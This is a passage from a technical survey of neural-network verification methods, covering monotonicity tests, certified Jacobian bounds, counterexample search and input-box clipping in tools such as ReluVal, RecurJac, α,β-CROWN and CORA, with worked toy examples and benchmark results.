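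Neurify was also designed for larger networks. On image classifiers with 784 inputs, Wang and colleagues first gave ReluVal the tighter output bounds they had developed for Neurify, which let it settle 15% more cases on average. They then replaced input bisection with neuron splitting, which let it settle up to 65% more. These results gave the team little reason to keep improving a test for boxes, but they don't show that the test was no longer useful on networks with five inputs.

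Meyer (2021), in *Reachability analysis of neural networks using mixed monotonicity*, uses a method closely related to the check to compute output bounds. The method evaluates the network at two opposite corners of a box, chosen from the signs of the derivatives. If every derivative keeps its sign, these two values are the exact bounds. If a derivative interval contains zero, the method chooses the corner according to the interval's midpoint and widens the bounds by the largest slope of the opposite sign times the width of that input's range.

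On the toy network's box [−3, −2] × [2.5, 3], Meyer's formula gives the exact range, [1.5, 4]. On [−1, 1] × [−1, 1], where both units are unstable, the corner values are 0 and 3. The slope with respect to each input can be −1 over a width of 2, so the formula widens the bounds by 4 at each end, to [−4, 7]. Plain interval arithmetic gives tighter bounds, [−2, 5].

To limit this problem, Meyer applies the formula to every run of consecutive layers and intersects the results. An ACAS Xu network has seven layers of weights, and therefore 28 such runs. The method also works for smooth activation functions and for some that are not monotone. It bounds the output but removes no part of the input box, so it is not a full counterpart of Hansen's test.

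The monotonicity check is hard to find among current verifiers that bisect inputs. For α,β-CROWN, Li and colleagues describe splitting the longest edge or using "smart branching", which estimates how much each split would improve the bound. *Closing the Loop* lists the same two types of rule. The settings that MathWorks reproduces for the ACAS Xu benchmark turn on input splitting and select the simpler rule. So do the configuration files that Frama-C hosts for CAISAR, a platform that runs several verifiers. None of these descriptions or settings mentions a monotonicity check.

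The CAISAR files also contain options for Marabou, a solver-based verifier, but these concern how to divide a problem and how long to spend on each part. *Learning to Split* (2025) tests Marabou on 180 ACAS Xu queries and compares rules for choosing splits, again without mentioning the check. The Intelligent Control Lab's documentation for the toolbox ModelVerification.jl names input bisection and a ReLU-splitting rule. This evidence comes from papers, documentation and settings, not source code, so one of the programs could still contain an undocumented check.

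The monotonicity check may have disappeared partly because newer verifiers no longer need an interval gradient to choose a split. According to *Closing the Loop*, smart branching typically uses the coefficients of the linear bound that the verifier has already computed. The sign of such a coefficient does not determine the sign of the derivative. For example, the line x is a lower bound for |x| and has a positive slope, but |x| decreases for negative x. A verifier that relies on these coefficients would need a separate calculation to bound the derivatives, whereas ReluVal could reuse the gradient from its splitting rule.

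## Certified Jacobian bounds and regions without stationary points

In deep networks, ReluVal's masks are often too loose to establish the sign of a partial derivative, so the monotonicity test fails. Later methods give much tighter bounds on the Jacobian. For a margin function, which has a single output, the Jacobian is the gradient. Most of these methods were designed to measure how sensitive a network is to small changes in its input, but a verifier could use the same bounds to discard boxes.

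### The gradient at a kink

A ReLU network may have no derivative where the input to one of its units is zero. Clarke's generalised gradient extends the gradient to such points. At a point x, it is the smallest convex set containing the limits of all convergent sequences of ordinary gradients taken at points that approach x. Where a ReLU network is differentiable, this set contains only the ordinary gradient.

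The slope of |x| is −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right, so its generalised gradient at zero is [−1, 1]. In the toy steering network, ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x + y), four linear pieces meet at the origin, with gradients (0, 0), (1, 2), (2, 3) and (−1, −1). The generalised gradient there is the parallelogram with these corners. The smallest box containing it is [−1, 2] × [−1, 3]. ReluVal's masks give the same box as the interval gradient on [−1, 1] × [−1, 1].

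The mean value theorem has a version for Lipschitz functions, which are functions whose steepness has an upper limit. For any two points a and b, there is a point between them whose generalised gradient contains a vector g with

f(b) − f(a) = g·(b − a).

Between −1 and 2, for example, |x| rises by 1 over a distance of 3, so its average slope is 1/3. Its derivative is never 1/3, but its generalised gradient at zero contains that value. This is why the definition uses a convex set and not just the limits.

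If a and b differ only in input j, the equation becomes f(b) − f(a) = gⱼ(bⱼ − aⱼ). If a strictly positive interval Gⱼ contains component j of every generalised gradient in the box, f increases with input j throughout the box, including across the kinks. This is enough for a verifier to collapse the box to a face. To delete the box, the verifier must also take the precaution described earlier for units whose input touches zero on a face.

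### RecurJac's recursive bounds

The interval backward pass is loose because it treats the partial derivatives in each layer as independent, even when they depend on the same ReLU. Consider a network with one input x in [0, 1] and two hidden layers:

u₁ = ReLU(x + 1), u₂ = ReLU(½ − x),

p = ReLU(2u₁ + u₂), q = ReLU(3u₁ + 2u₂ − 5),

f = p + q.

Here u₁ and p are always active, while u₂ and q are unstable. If s is the slope of the ReLU in q, the derivative of f is 2 + 3s with respect to u₁ and 1 + 2s with respect to u₂. These lie in [2, 5] and [1, 3]. Since u₁ rises with x at slope 1 and u₂ falls with a slope between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic gives

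[2, 5] − [0, 1]·[1, 3] = [−1, 5].

The monotonicity test therefore fails. But a derivative of −1 would require s to be 0 in the first interval and 1 in the second.

*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) avoids this inconsistency. Its algorithm first uses the interval [1, 3] to establish that f increases with u₂. Since u₂ falls as x rises, the derivative is lowest when the slope of u₂'s ReLU is 1. With this slope fixed, the algorithm can combine the weights of the two layers, and the derivative becomes (2 − 1) + (3 − 2)s = 1 + s, which is at least 1. For the upper bound, the algorithm sets the same slope to 0 and gets 2 + 3s, which is at most 5. The result, [1, 5], is exact because f has slopes of 1, 2 and 5 on this box. The monotonicity test can now collapse the box to the point x = 0.

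The algorithm handles a deeper network by repeatedly combining two layers, since each step leaves a shallower network of the same form. Where the sign of a partial derivative is uncertain, it uses interval bounds instead. The method also works for leaky ReLU, tanh and sigmoid networks, because it requires only that the slope of the activation function lie between zero and some constant.

### How far a region without stationary points extends

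Zhang and colleagues used these bounds to look for regions where the gradient cannot be zero. A region contains no stationary point if even one partial derivative keeps its sign throughout, which is also the premise of the monotonicity test.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 2 to 10 layers on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 20 neurons in each hidden layer. The networks used leaky ReLUs, which have a slope of 0.3 for negative inputs instead of 0. For 500 images of the digit 1, they found the largest distance around each image within which at least one partial derivative of the score for "1" provably keeps its sign. The average distance fell steadily as the networks became deeper. For the two-layer network it was infinite, so that network's score has no stationary points.

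The leaky ReLUs help explain the infinite distance. In a two-layer network, the derivative with respect to a pixel is a sum with one term for each hidden neuron. Let P be the sum of the positive terms when every slope is 1, and N the total size of the negative ones. Since every slope is between 0.3 and 1, the derivative is at least 0.3P − N, so it is positive everywhere if P is more than about 3.3 times N. Only one of the 784 pixels has to meet this condition, or the equivalent one for a negative derivative. With ordinary ReLUs, the slopes could all be zero, so this method could never prove that a derivative keeps its sign over the whole input space.

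A single fixed sign can be enough for a verifier to delete an interior box. If the box is the whole search region, though, the sign removes only one of the 784 input pixels from the search. Zhang and colleagues took the shrinking regions to suggest that the closest adversarial example, the smallest change to an image that alters its classification, is harder to find in deeper networks. They did not use the signs to delete boxes or remove inputs.

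They did use the sizes of the derivatives to verify robustness. A local Lipschitz constant L limits how fast the margin can change within a region. If the margin at the centre is m, no point closer than m/L can have a negative margin, provided that L is valid out to that distance. This is the same inference as Hansen's linear Taylor step with the best known value fixed at 0, applied once to the whole region without bisection. Zhang and colleagues improved it by using smaller Lipschitz constants close to the centre. RecurJac's average certified distance was 25% larger than that of Fast-Lip, an earlier method that doesn't use recursion, on an ordinary three-layer network, and 74% larger on a four-layer network trained to resist adversarial examples. Both figures are for changing the classification to the runner-up label.

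### Linear bounds on the backward pass

RecurJac still loses precision where the sign of a partial derivative is uncertain. In *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022) reduce this loss with the kind of linear bounds that α,β-CROWN uses for network outputs.

At each ReLU, the backward pass multiplies a partial derivative J by a slope d. If J lies in [L, U] and the unit is unstable, d can be anything from 0 to 1. When L is negative and U is positive, the product Jd lies between min(J, 0) and max(J, 0). RecurJac replaces these limits with the constants L and U. Shi and colleagues instead use two straight lines:

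−L(J − U)/(U − L) ≤ Jd ≤ U(J − L)/(U − L).

They prove that no other pair of lines is tighter. Averaged over J, the gap between the lines is half the gap between RecurJac's constants. The lines also keep the dependence on J, so later terms can cancel.

For example, suppose the derivative of a network is Jd + K, where J = 2s − 1 and K = 1.5 − s both depend on the slope s of the same unstable ReLU. Then J lies in [−1, 1] and K in [0.5, 1.5], so RecurJac's lower bound is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. The lower line gives Jd ≥ (J − 1)/2 = s − 1. Adding K cancels s and gives a lower bound of 0.5, which proves that the derivative is always positive, whereas RecurJac's bound does not.

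The method can also use branch and bound, splitting neurons instead of the input box. It picks an unstable ReLU and sets its slope to 0 in one subproblem and 1 in the other. The aim is to tighten the upper bound on the size of the gradient, so the search never discards part of the input region.

On a three-layer MNIST network, RecurJac's average Lipschitz bound was 1,091. The linear bounds reduced this to 688, and a minute of branching reduced it further to 397. The improvement was larger on bigger networks. On a six-layer convolutional network for TinyImageNet, the bound fell from about 714,000 to 25,000.

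The linear method's advantage over RecurJac also depends on the size of the box. On a small synthetic problem, both methods gave the exact value of 15.49 when each input could vary by 0.01 in either direction. When the inputs could vary by 0.2, RecurJac gave 65.28 and the linear method gave 40.34. In a verifier that bisects inputs, the linear method's tighter bounds would therefore help mainly on larger boxes, where a successful test saves the most work.

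Shi and colleagues also tested whether their bounds could prove monotonicity. They trained a network on the Adult census dataset to predict whether a person has a high income. For each of 100 people, they let one feature vary over its full range in the data and held the others fixed. The table gives the share of people for whom each method proved that the score for high income always rises with the feature.

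| Feature | RecurJac | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Years of education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Hours worked per week | 95% | 98% |

Neither method proved that the score always falls as any one of these features increases. The gains of 3 to 8 percentage points are modest compared with the improvement in the Lipschitz bounds. This may be because many of the remaining scores rise in some places and fall in others, in which case no bound could prove monotonicity. Each proof in the table would let a verifier replace the feature's range with one endpoint, but Shi and colleagues present monotonicity as a useful property in itself and do not use it to speed up verification.

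### Rigorous rounding and completeness

*A domain-theoretic framework for robustness analysis of neural networks* (Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues, 2023) focuses on making gradient bounds fully rigorous. Domain theory is a branch of mathematics that describes computation as a series of increasingly precise approximations, such as narrowing intervals. Abbas Edalat defined its generalised derivative directly in terms of the inclusion that the monotonicity test needs. A set of slopes is valid on a region if, for any two points there, some slope in the set accounts for the difference in f. Edalat proved that this derivative equals Clarke's generalised gradient for Lipschitz functions.

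Their program, lipDT, uses interval arithmetic with outward rounding to bound the generalised gradient. To find the point where the gradient is largest, it bounds the size of the gradient on each box, discards any box whose upper bound is below the highest lower bound found so far, and bisects the remaining boxes along every input. The discarding step is Hansen's cutoff test applied to the size of the gradient instead of the network's output. The discarded boxes cannot contain the steepest point, but they could still contain the point with the lowest margin.

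Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues prove that, with enough time and memory, lipDT can find the Lipschitz constant to any desired accuracy. The proof covers differentiable networks and ReLU networks in general position. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer, general position means that no two kink lines are parallel and no three meet at a point. Almost every choice of weights puts a ReLU network in general position.

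The constant function ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) shows why some condition is necessary. Both kinks are at zero, so the interval derivative there is [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1], and bisection never improves it. Moving one kink slightly gives ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.01). On [−1, 1], the interval derivative is still [−1, 1], although the true slopes are 0, 1 and 0. But a box narrower than 0.01 contains at most one kink, so the lower bound on the derivative there is never negative.

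The same reasoning applies to the monotonicity test. In a network covered by the theorem, if a generalised partial derivative is strictly positive at every point of a closed box, finitely many bisections are enough to prove it, though loose bounds can increase the number needed.

Rounding errors are a separate problem. In one experiment, Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues placed a box 2 × 10⁻⁷ wide where two kinks cross in a network with two inputs. The true Lipschitz constant was about 0.323, but Fast-Lip and two other methods that are sound in exact arithmetic all returned 0.041, which is 87% too low. As the box around that point grew, their results eventually agreed with lipDT's. But a verifier that bisects a unit interval about 22 times reaches boxes as small as the original one. If rounding errors can hide a kink in such a box, the monotonicity test could delete a box that contains the minimum.

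The rigorous method took 8 milliseconds on this network, compared with 0.8 for Fast-Lip. Its running time grows almost in proportion to the network's depth and width, but each round of bisection splits a box with n inputs into 2ⁿ boxes. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues consider it practical for up to about ten inputs under favourable conditions, which covers the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. On a network with 784 inputs, lipDT could run only without bisection.

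### The cost of a Jacobian bound

With plain intervals, bounding the output takes one forward pass. Bounding the gradient as well adds a backward pass of similar length, which roughly doubles the work for each box.

With linear bounds, most of the computation goes into bounding the inputs of the hidden units, which takes on the order of H²n³ operations for a network with H layers of n units each. A tight Jacobian bound can reuse these results, but it also needs bounds on the partial derivatives in every layer. As a rough estimate, this adds about as much computation as one more function bound. The ratio in practice depends on the program and on how much it can reuse from earlier boxes.

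Zhang and colleagues compare how long different Jacobian bounds take to compute. RecurJac takes at most H times as long as Fast-Lip. On a ten-layer network for small colour images, RecurJac took 10.5 seconds and Fast-Lip took 2.4. A version of RecurJac that starts from the inputs usually gives slightly tighter bounds, but it took an hour or more on this network because it repeats the calculation for each of the 3,072 inputs. A network with five inputs would need only five repetitions, so this version might suit the networks for which verifiers bisect inputs.

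The extra bound saves time only if it avoids enough work. Suppose it takes as long to compute as one function bound, and a successful test deletes the box. If the verifier would otherwise bisect the box once and finish, a successful test avoids two function bounds, so the test must succeed more than half the time to save time on average. If it would otherwise need four levels of bisection, a successful test avoids 30 function bounds, and the test only has to succeed more than one time in 30.

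ReluVal's check saved about 17% of the running time by reusing a gradient. That saving would not justify doubling the work on every box. A verifier could compute Jacobian bounds only on selected boxes. It could first evaluate ordinary gradients at a few points, which takes little time, and skip the Jacobian bound if every partial derivative changes sign among those points.

### Gradient bounds in verifiers that bisect inputs

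Some verifiers already compute gradient bounds but use them for other purposes. *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) describes a branch-and-bound verifier for networks that compute polynomials. It uses interval arithmetic to bound the output, gradient and Hessian over a box of inputs. Hansen's derivative tests require these quantities, but the verifier uses them to tighten its lower bounds on the margin. Meyer suggests combining mixed-monotonicity bounds with input splitting, but there too the derivatives only help to bound the output.

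α,β-CROWN can also bound Jacobians. Li and colleagues explain how it adds the steps of the gradient calculation to the network's computation graph and then bounds the result like any other output. This is useful for proving that a control system is stable. Such proofs often use a Lyapunov function V, which must decrease as the system moves, so the property to verify contains the gradient of V. Here the gradient is part of the margin function itself. A monotonicity test on that margin would need the second derivatives of V.

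The developers of these tools know how to bound Jacobians. Huan Zhang and Cho-Jui Hsieh worked on CROWN, one of the methods behind α,β-CROWN, and also on two methods that bound Jacobians, RecurJac and the linear method of Shi and colleagues. Yet Ladner and colleagues include neither Jacobian method in their list of the work on which the 2026 version of α,β-CROWN builds. Gradient bounds in earlier verifiers are also easy to overlook. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues class the interval method of Wang and colleagues among those applied to the network rather than its gradient, although Wang and colleagues' ReluVal also computes an interval gradient.

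Another approach is to train networks so that the signs are easier to establish. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) checks that a network is monotone in chosen inputs by using mixed-integer programming to minimise the partial derivatives over the whole domain. A verifier could reuse one such proof for every later box. For example, if the margin is monotone in two of five inputs, the verifier can fix those two at the start and bisect only the other three.

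*Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) uses networks of the form f = a − b, where a and b never decrease when any input increases. On a box with lowest corner l and highest corner h, the output must lie between a(l) − b(h) and a(h) − b(l). Evaluating a and b at both corners therefore gives certified bounds without a Jacobian. But these bounds can be loose when f is not monotone. For |x| on [−1, 1], taking a = ReLU(x) and b = −ReLU(−x) gives [0, 2] instead of the true range [0, 1]. No other choice of a and b gives a narrower interval, because the interval's width must be at least the total amount by which f falls and rises across the box.

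## The cutoff test with a fixed threshold, and Clip-and-Verify (2025)

Every verifier that bisects the input box uses the cutoff test, but not all of them use the monotonicity test. A verifier fixes the best known value at 0 from the start, which changes how the rest of the search works.

Finding a point with a positive margin no longer helps to discard boxes. On the toy steering network, for example, the margin at the centre of the box is 9. The verifier already discards every box with a lower bound above 0, including those with a lower bound above 9.

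The order in which the verifier takes boxes also matters less. If the property holds, the verifier has to split every box whose lower bound isn't positive, so the total number of boxes is the same in any order, as long as the bounds and the splitting rule depend only on the box. The order affects only how much memory the search needs and, if the property fails, how soon it reaches a counterexample.

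The best known value becomes useful again when someone wants the exact minimum margin or output range, as in α,β-CROWN's minimisation mode.

### Looking for a counterexample

ReluVal evaluates the network at the midpoint of each box that it cannot verify, just as Hansen's algorithm does. If it finds a violation there, it reports the point and by default stops analysing that box. Later tools put more effort into choosing the point. A small network shows why this can help. Its margin is

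m(x₁, x₂) = ½ + ReLU(x₁ − 7x₂ + 6) − ReLU(5x₁ − x₂ − 7),

with x₁ in [−1, 2] and x₂ in [−2, 1]. The weights and the box come from a worked example in *Clip-and-Verify*; the ½ is an addition. Negative margins occur only in a tiny triangle at the corner (2, 1), which covers about 1/1,700 of the box.

The midpoint, (0.5, −0.5), has a margin of 10.5, so testing it finds no violation. A gradient attack repeatedly moves in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. Starting from the midpoint, it reaches (0.3, 0.9), where both units switch off. The margin there is ½ and the gradient beyond is zero, so the attack stalls and would need another starting point to find the violation. Wang and colleagues also stress that gradient attacks depend heavily on their starting points. On the aircraft networks, ReluVal found on average 50% more counterexamples than the Carlini–Wagner attack, a strong gradient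 method at the time.

A third option is to use the linear lower bound that many verifiers compute anyway. On this box, the inputs to the two ReLUs range over [−2, 22] and [−13, 5]. The first ReLU is never less than its input z. The second is never more than 5(z + 13)/18, the straight line joining the ends of its graph. Substituting these gives

m(x₁, x₂) ≥ (87 − 7x₁ − 121x₂)/18.

The right-hand side is lowest at the corner (2, 1). The network's output there is −½, so the corner is a counterexample. The verifier CORA also takes test points from its output bounds. It picks a point on the boundary of the computed output set and tests the corresponding input, as Koller, Ladner and Althoff describe in *Out of the Shadows* (2025).

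The tool descriptions Ladner and colleagues collected for the 2026 competition show several approaches. SuperSimple runs projected gradient descent, which moves any point that leaves the box back inside, before trying to prove the property. NNV starts with a fixed number of samples. Agate runs an attack and a branch-and-bound search in parallel. SobolBox spreads test points evenly over the box and improves the most promising ones with ordinary optimisation methods. It can also report that a property holds if the output range it has found contains no violation, but its developer acknowledges that this is not a proof.

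### Checking a reported violation

Rounding can make a small positive margin look negative. Wang and colleagues found that some counterexamples that the earlier verifier Reluplex reported were false alarms of this kind.

A verifier could guard against such errors the way Hansen's algorithm does, by using interval arithmetic even at single points. If the whole interval for the margin at a point lies below 0, the point is certainly a violation in exact arithmetic. But a deployed network runs in floating point, so its output there could still differ slightly from the exact value.

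The competition changed its rules in 2026 because of this problem. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions within a small tolerance, which effectively changed the property. One tool could prove the original property while another found a violation of the relaxed one, and both could count as correct. Now the input must satisfy its limits exactly, and a fixed version of a standard program computes the output. If the output misses the condition for a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but its answer cannot count against a tool that reported a proof. A wrong answer loses 150 points and a correct one earns only 10, so developers have a strong reason to make their tools check counterexamples. Agate came last of 13, partly because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

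### Removing part of a box with a linear bound

The basic cutoff test keeps or discards a whole box. Zhou and colleagues noticed that a linear bound often proves the property on part of a box even when it fails on the whole. Verifiers had generally used the bound only to compute a minimum. *Clip-and-Verify* uses it again to remove the part already proved:

1. Compute a linear function that lies below the margin throughout the box: m(x) ≥ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c.
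2. Find the minimum of this function over the box. If it is positive, discard the box.
3. Otherwise, note that any violation must satisfy a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + c ≤ 0, because the margin is positive wherever the linear function is.
4. For each input xᵢ, set the other inputs to the values that make their terms as small as possible, and solve the inequality for xᵢ. If aᵢ is positive, this gives an upper limit on xᵢ. If aᵢ is negative, it gives a lower limit.
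5. Shrink the box to these limits and compute new bounds on it.

Suppose the margin is at least x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 on [0, 1] × [0, 1]. The minimum of this function is −1, so the cutoff test cannot discard the box. A violation can occur only where x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1. Since x₁ is at least 0, x₂ can be at most 0.5. Since x₂ is at least 0, x₁ can be at most 1, which is already its upper bound. The new box is [0, 1] × [0, 0.5], half the size of the old one.

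Zhou and colleagues call this relaxed clipping. The points that satisfy the inequality form a triangle with half the area of the new box, but no smaller box contains them all, so applying the same inequality again would remove nothing. Shrinking the box further requires a new linear bound, which is usually tighter on the new box because fewer neurons are unstable there.

On the two-unit network above, a violation needs 7x₁ + 121x₂ ≥ 87. Since x₁ is at most 2, x₂ must be at least 73/121, or about 0.603. One clip therefore removes 87% of the box and keeps the small triangle of violations.

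After a clip, a lower bound of 0.3 on the remaining box proves only that the margin is positive on the original box, not that it is at least 0.3 there. This is enough for a verifier, but an optimiser would have to replace the 0 in the inequality with the best known value. In the first example, a best known value of −0.5 would give x₁ ≤ 0.5 and x₂ ≤ 0.25, leaving an eighth of the box.

Zhou and colleagues also found that clipping works better after a split than before it. If the verifier first cuts the unit box at x₁ = 0.5, the inequality x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1 applies to both halves. x₂ can then be as large as 0.5 on the left half but only 0.25 on the right, where x₁ is at least 0.5. The two clipped boxes together cover 37.5% of the original box, compared with 50% if the verifier clips before splitting.

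Clipping can become ineffective when there are many inputs, because each new limit assumes that all the other inputs take their most favourable values. With ten inputs in [0, 1], for example, the inequality x₁ + … + x₁₀ ≤ 1 holds in only about one part in 3.6 million of the box. But each input can still reach 1 if the others are 0, so clipping removes nothing.

The new limits also need outward rounding. In the first example, rounding the limit on x₂ down from 0.5 could remove a violation. Zhou and colleagues do not discuss this.

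### Several inequalities

Some properties have several conditions, each with its own linear bound. How a verifier can combine these bounds depends on whether a violation has to break all the conditions or just one.

Suppose two scores u and v depend on an input x in [0, 1], and their linear bounds are u ≥ x − 0.3 and v ≥ 0.7 − x. Then u can fail to be positive only if x ≤ 0.3, and v only if x ≥ 0.7. If the property is that at least one score is positive, a violation requires both to fail at the same x, which is impossible, so the property holds. If the property is that both scores are positive, one failure is enough to violate it. The verifier must then keep both [0, 0.3] and [0.7, 1], because requiring both inequalities at once would leave no x and produce an invalid proof.

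*Clip-and-Verify* does not make this distinction clear. It considers conditions joined by "and", and says the verifier can collect all their bounds and use them together. The program may treat the conditions as separate cases, but the paper doesn't explain how.

When all the inequalities do apply at once, the verifier can clip with each one separately and keep the tightest limits, which suits graphics processors because the calculations can run in parallel. It can also apply them one after another, using each improved limit immediately, as Hansen's Newton step does. This may remove more, but the order matters. For example, take the inequalities x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ on the unit box. Applying the first gives x₂ ≤ 0.5, and the second then gives x₁ ≤ 0.5. In the opposite order, x₁ ≤ x₂ removes nothing, and the other inequality gives only x₂ ≤ 0.5. If any input's lower limit ends up above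 its upper limit, the box contains no violation and the verifier can discard it.

Splitting a neuron fixes its ReLU as active or inactive, which restricts the input region. A linear bound on the neuron turns this restriction into a linear inequality that clipping can use. Unlike the monotonicity test, clipping still works after such a split, because it only requires a box that contains the remaining region.

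### Tighter bounds on hidden neurons

The same inequalities can tighten the bounds on hidden neurons directly. Suppose a neuron in the first example has the input

z = 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 3.5.

On the original unit box, z can be as high as 1.5. On the clipped box, it can still reach 0.5, so the neuron is unstable. But any violation satisfies x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 ≤ 0, so subtracting this expression from z can only increase it:

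z ≤ z − (x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) = 2x₁ − 2.5 ≤ −0.5.

The neuron is therefore inactive at every possible violation, and the verifier can treat its output as zero. The verifier could not prove this from the clipped box alone, because the box includes points outside the triangle, such as (1, 0.5).

Zhou and colleagues call this complete clipping. In general, the verifier subtracts β times the inequality and looks for the nonnegative β that gives the tightest bound. The bound is piecewise linear in β, with breakpoints where the coefficient of some input becomes zero. For a single inequality, the verifier can find the best β exactly by sorting these breakpoints and checking where the slope changes sign. With n inputs, this takes on the order of n log n operations.

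With several inequalities, the method adjusts one multiplier at a time. The resulting bound is always valid but may not be the best possible. On one difficult ACAS Xu problem, a round of these calculations took 0.0028 seconds. A commercial linear programming solver limited to ten iterations took 2.47 seconds and was only slightly more accurate.

### How much clipping saved

Zhou and colleagues tested clipping on three benchmarks that verifiers usually solve by input bisection. The table gives the number of subproblems and the total time for the problems each version verified.

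| Version | Control stability (LSNC) | ACAS Xu | Computer systems (NN4Sys) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN without clipping | 142.3 million, 115 s | 7.15 million, 281 s | 4.44 million, 1,581 s |
| Relaxed clipping | 92.4 million, 99 s | 3.12 million, 151 s | 2.69 million, 1,194 s |
| Relaxed clipping after the split | 66.4 million, 98 s | 2.56 million, 150 s | 2.30 million, 1,166 s |
| Complete clipping | 5.3 million, 84 s | 1.53 million, 169 s | 2.14 million, 2,846 s |

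Complete clipping reduced the number of subproblems by 96%, 79% and 52% on the three benchmarks, but its effect on time was much less consistent. On LSNC, each subproblem took about 20 times as long as without clipping, so the total time fell by only 27%. On NN4Sys, complete clipping took 80% longer than no clipping. Relaxed clipping saved time on all three benchmarks because it needs only a few operations per input.

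The subproblem counts are probably more reliable than the times. Judging by the labels in the paper, the times without clipping may come from the 2024 competition, and so possibly from different hardware.

Most of the ACAS Xu problems were easy, and clipping hardly changed their average time of about one second. It saved much more time on two hard problems. On the first, relaxed clipping after the split reduced the number of subproblems from 5.5 million to 230,000 and the time from 19.2 seconds to 2.6. On the second, α,β-CROWN without clipping reached the 120-second time limit, while every version with clipping finished in under 10 seconds, which raised the number of problems verified from 138 to 139.

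The largest gains were on stability proofs for neural network controllers. For a model of a quadrotor drone moving in a vertical plane, α,β-CROWN without clipping did not finish in three days. Relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours and complete clipping in 22, after about 1.1 billion subproblems. On a version with a larger region, only complete clipping finished, in 29 hours. The quadrotor model has only six inputs, so a problem with few inputs can still require a long search.

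Clipping also helped on image classifiers, where the verifier splits neurons. Adding it to one version of α,β-CROWN increased the number of verified properties from 119 to 126 on a CIFAR-100 benchmark and from 135 to 140 on TinyImageNet.

### Hansen's linear step on the same network

Relaxed clipping has the same form as Hansen's linear step, but Hansen's step takes an interval for each slope from the interval gradient and starts from the exact function value at the centre. Clipping takes a single slope for each input from the linear bound and needs no gradient. In this respect it is closer to the cut that the linear bounds from the 2009 Delft paper make possible.

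On the two-unit network, clipping removed 87% of the box, more than the 64% that Hansen's step removes. Both units are unstable, so the interval gradient of the margin is ([−5, 1], [−7, 1]). The margin at the centre is 10.5, and moving x₁ by up to 1.5 could reduce it by 7.5, leaving 3. To reduce the remaining 3 to zero, x₂ must rise by at least 3/7. Hansen's step therefore removes the points where x₂ is below about −0.07.

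But Hansen's step can remove the middle of a box, which a single linear inequality cannot do. For example, the margin 1 − |x| on [−1.2, 1.2] is negative near both ends. Writing |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and bounding each ReLU from above by a straight line gives |x| ≤ 1.2. The linear lower bound on the margin is therefore the constant −0.2, so clipping removes nothing. Hansen's step uses the margin's value of 1 at x = 0 and its slopes, which lie in [−1, 1]. These imply that the margin is positive wherever |x| < 1, so the step removes 83% of the interval and leaves a short piece at each end.

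Therefore, neither step is always better. A verifier could use both, particularly if it already computes an interval gradient, but *Clip-and-Verify* does not test this combination.

### Contractors and INVPROP

Researchers in interval analysis already used the general name "contractor" for steps like this one, which shrink a box without losing any point that satisfies a given constraint. *Clip-and-Verify* cites no work on contractors or interval optimisation, though it uses the term "box-consistency" once, without a reference. The closest method it cites is Contract-Simple, from 2020, which uses one output inequality to shrink a zonotope, a symmetric shape with flat sides.

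*Incremental Symbolic Bounded Model Checking of Software Using Interval Methods via Contractors* (2020) uses a forward-backward contractor to check ordinary programs. The forward pass computes an interval for the constraint, and the backward pass uses the values the constraint permits to narrow each variable. For x₁ + 2x₂ − 1 ≤ 0 on the unit box, the forward pass gives [−1, 2], which the constraint reduces to [−1, 0]. Solving backward for x₂ then gives an upper limit of 0.5, the same limit that clipping gives. Hansen and Walster's hull consistency works in much the same way.

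A contractor can also work backward through the network without using a linear bound. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) describes an earlier method that does this for sigmoid networks. Because the sigmoid always increases, the method can apply its inverse to both ends of an interval. In one experiment with two inputs, the intervals became empty because the input and output constraints were incompatible. *BernBRS* (2026) uses a similar layer-by-layer backward pass for networks whose activation functions are Bernstein polynomials.

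α,β-CROWN had a way to use output constraints before *Clip-and-Verify*. Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, introduced INVPROP, which bounds the set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. For verification, it minimises the margin only over inputs where the margin is at most 0. If there are no such inputs, the property holds. INVPROP uses this condition to tighten the bounds on both inputs and hidden neurons, and it repeats the process because a tighter bound in one layer can improve the others. But it has to optimise each bound separately, whereas relaxed clipping reuses a bound that the verifier has already computed.

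INVPROP bounded the inputs tightly in a control problem with two variables. Its region for the states that lead to a collision with an obstacle ten steps later was 1.46 times their true volume. The previous method's region was about 4,000 times the true volume and took more than twice as long to compute. In the tests on image classifiers, Kotha and colleagues tightened the bounds on hidden neurons but not on the inputs. On 116 difficult object-detection problems, the tighter bounds raised the number verified from 48 to 54. *Clip-and-Verify* does not cite INVPROP, although Huan Zhang is an author of both papers.

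### Which verifiers clip the input region

At least two current verifiers shrink the input region in this way. Zhou and colleagues describe *Clip-and-Verify* as part of α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2025 and 2026. The team did not mention clipping by name in its 2026 entry, so it is unclear which benchmarks it used clipping on.

CORA, which came sixth in 2026, uses zonotopes instead of linear bounds. It expresses the inputs and outputs in terms of the same factors, each between −1 and 1, and adds more factors for approximation errors. A condition on the outputs becomes a condition on the factors, and therefore on the inputs. In an example from Koller and colleagues, the first output is 1 + ½β₁ − ½β₂ and is unsafe if it is at least 1.5. An unsafe output requires β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1, so β₁ cannot be negative and β₂ cannot be positive. This leaves only a quarter of the original square of factor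 values that can contain a violation. Like α,β-CROWN with clipping, CORA splits the input set before shrinking the pieces.

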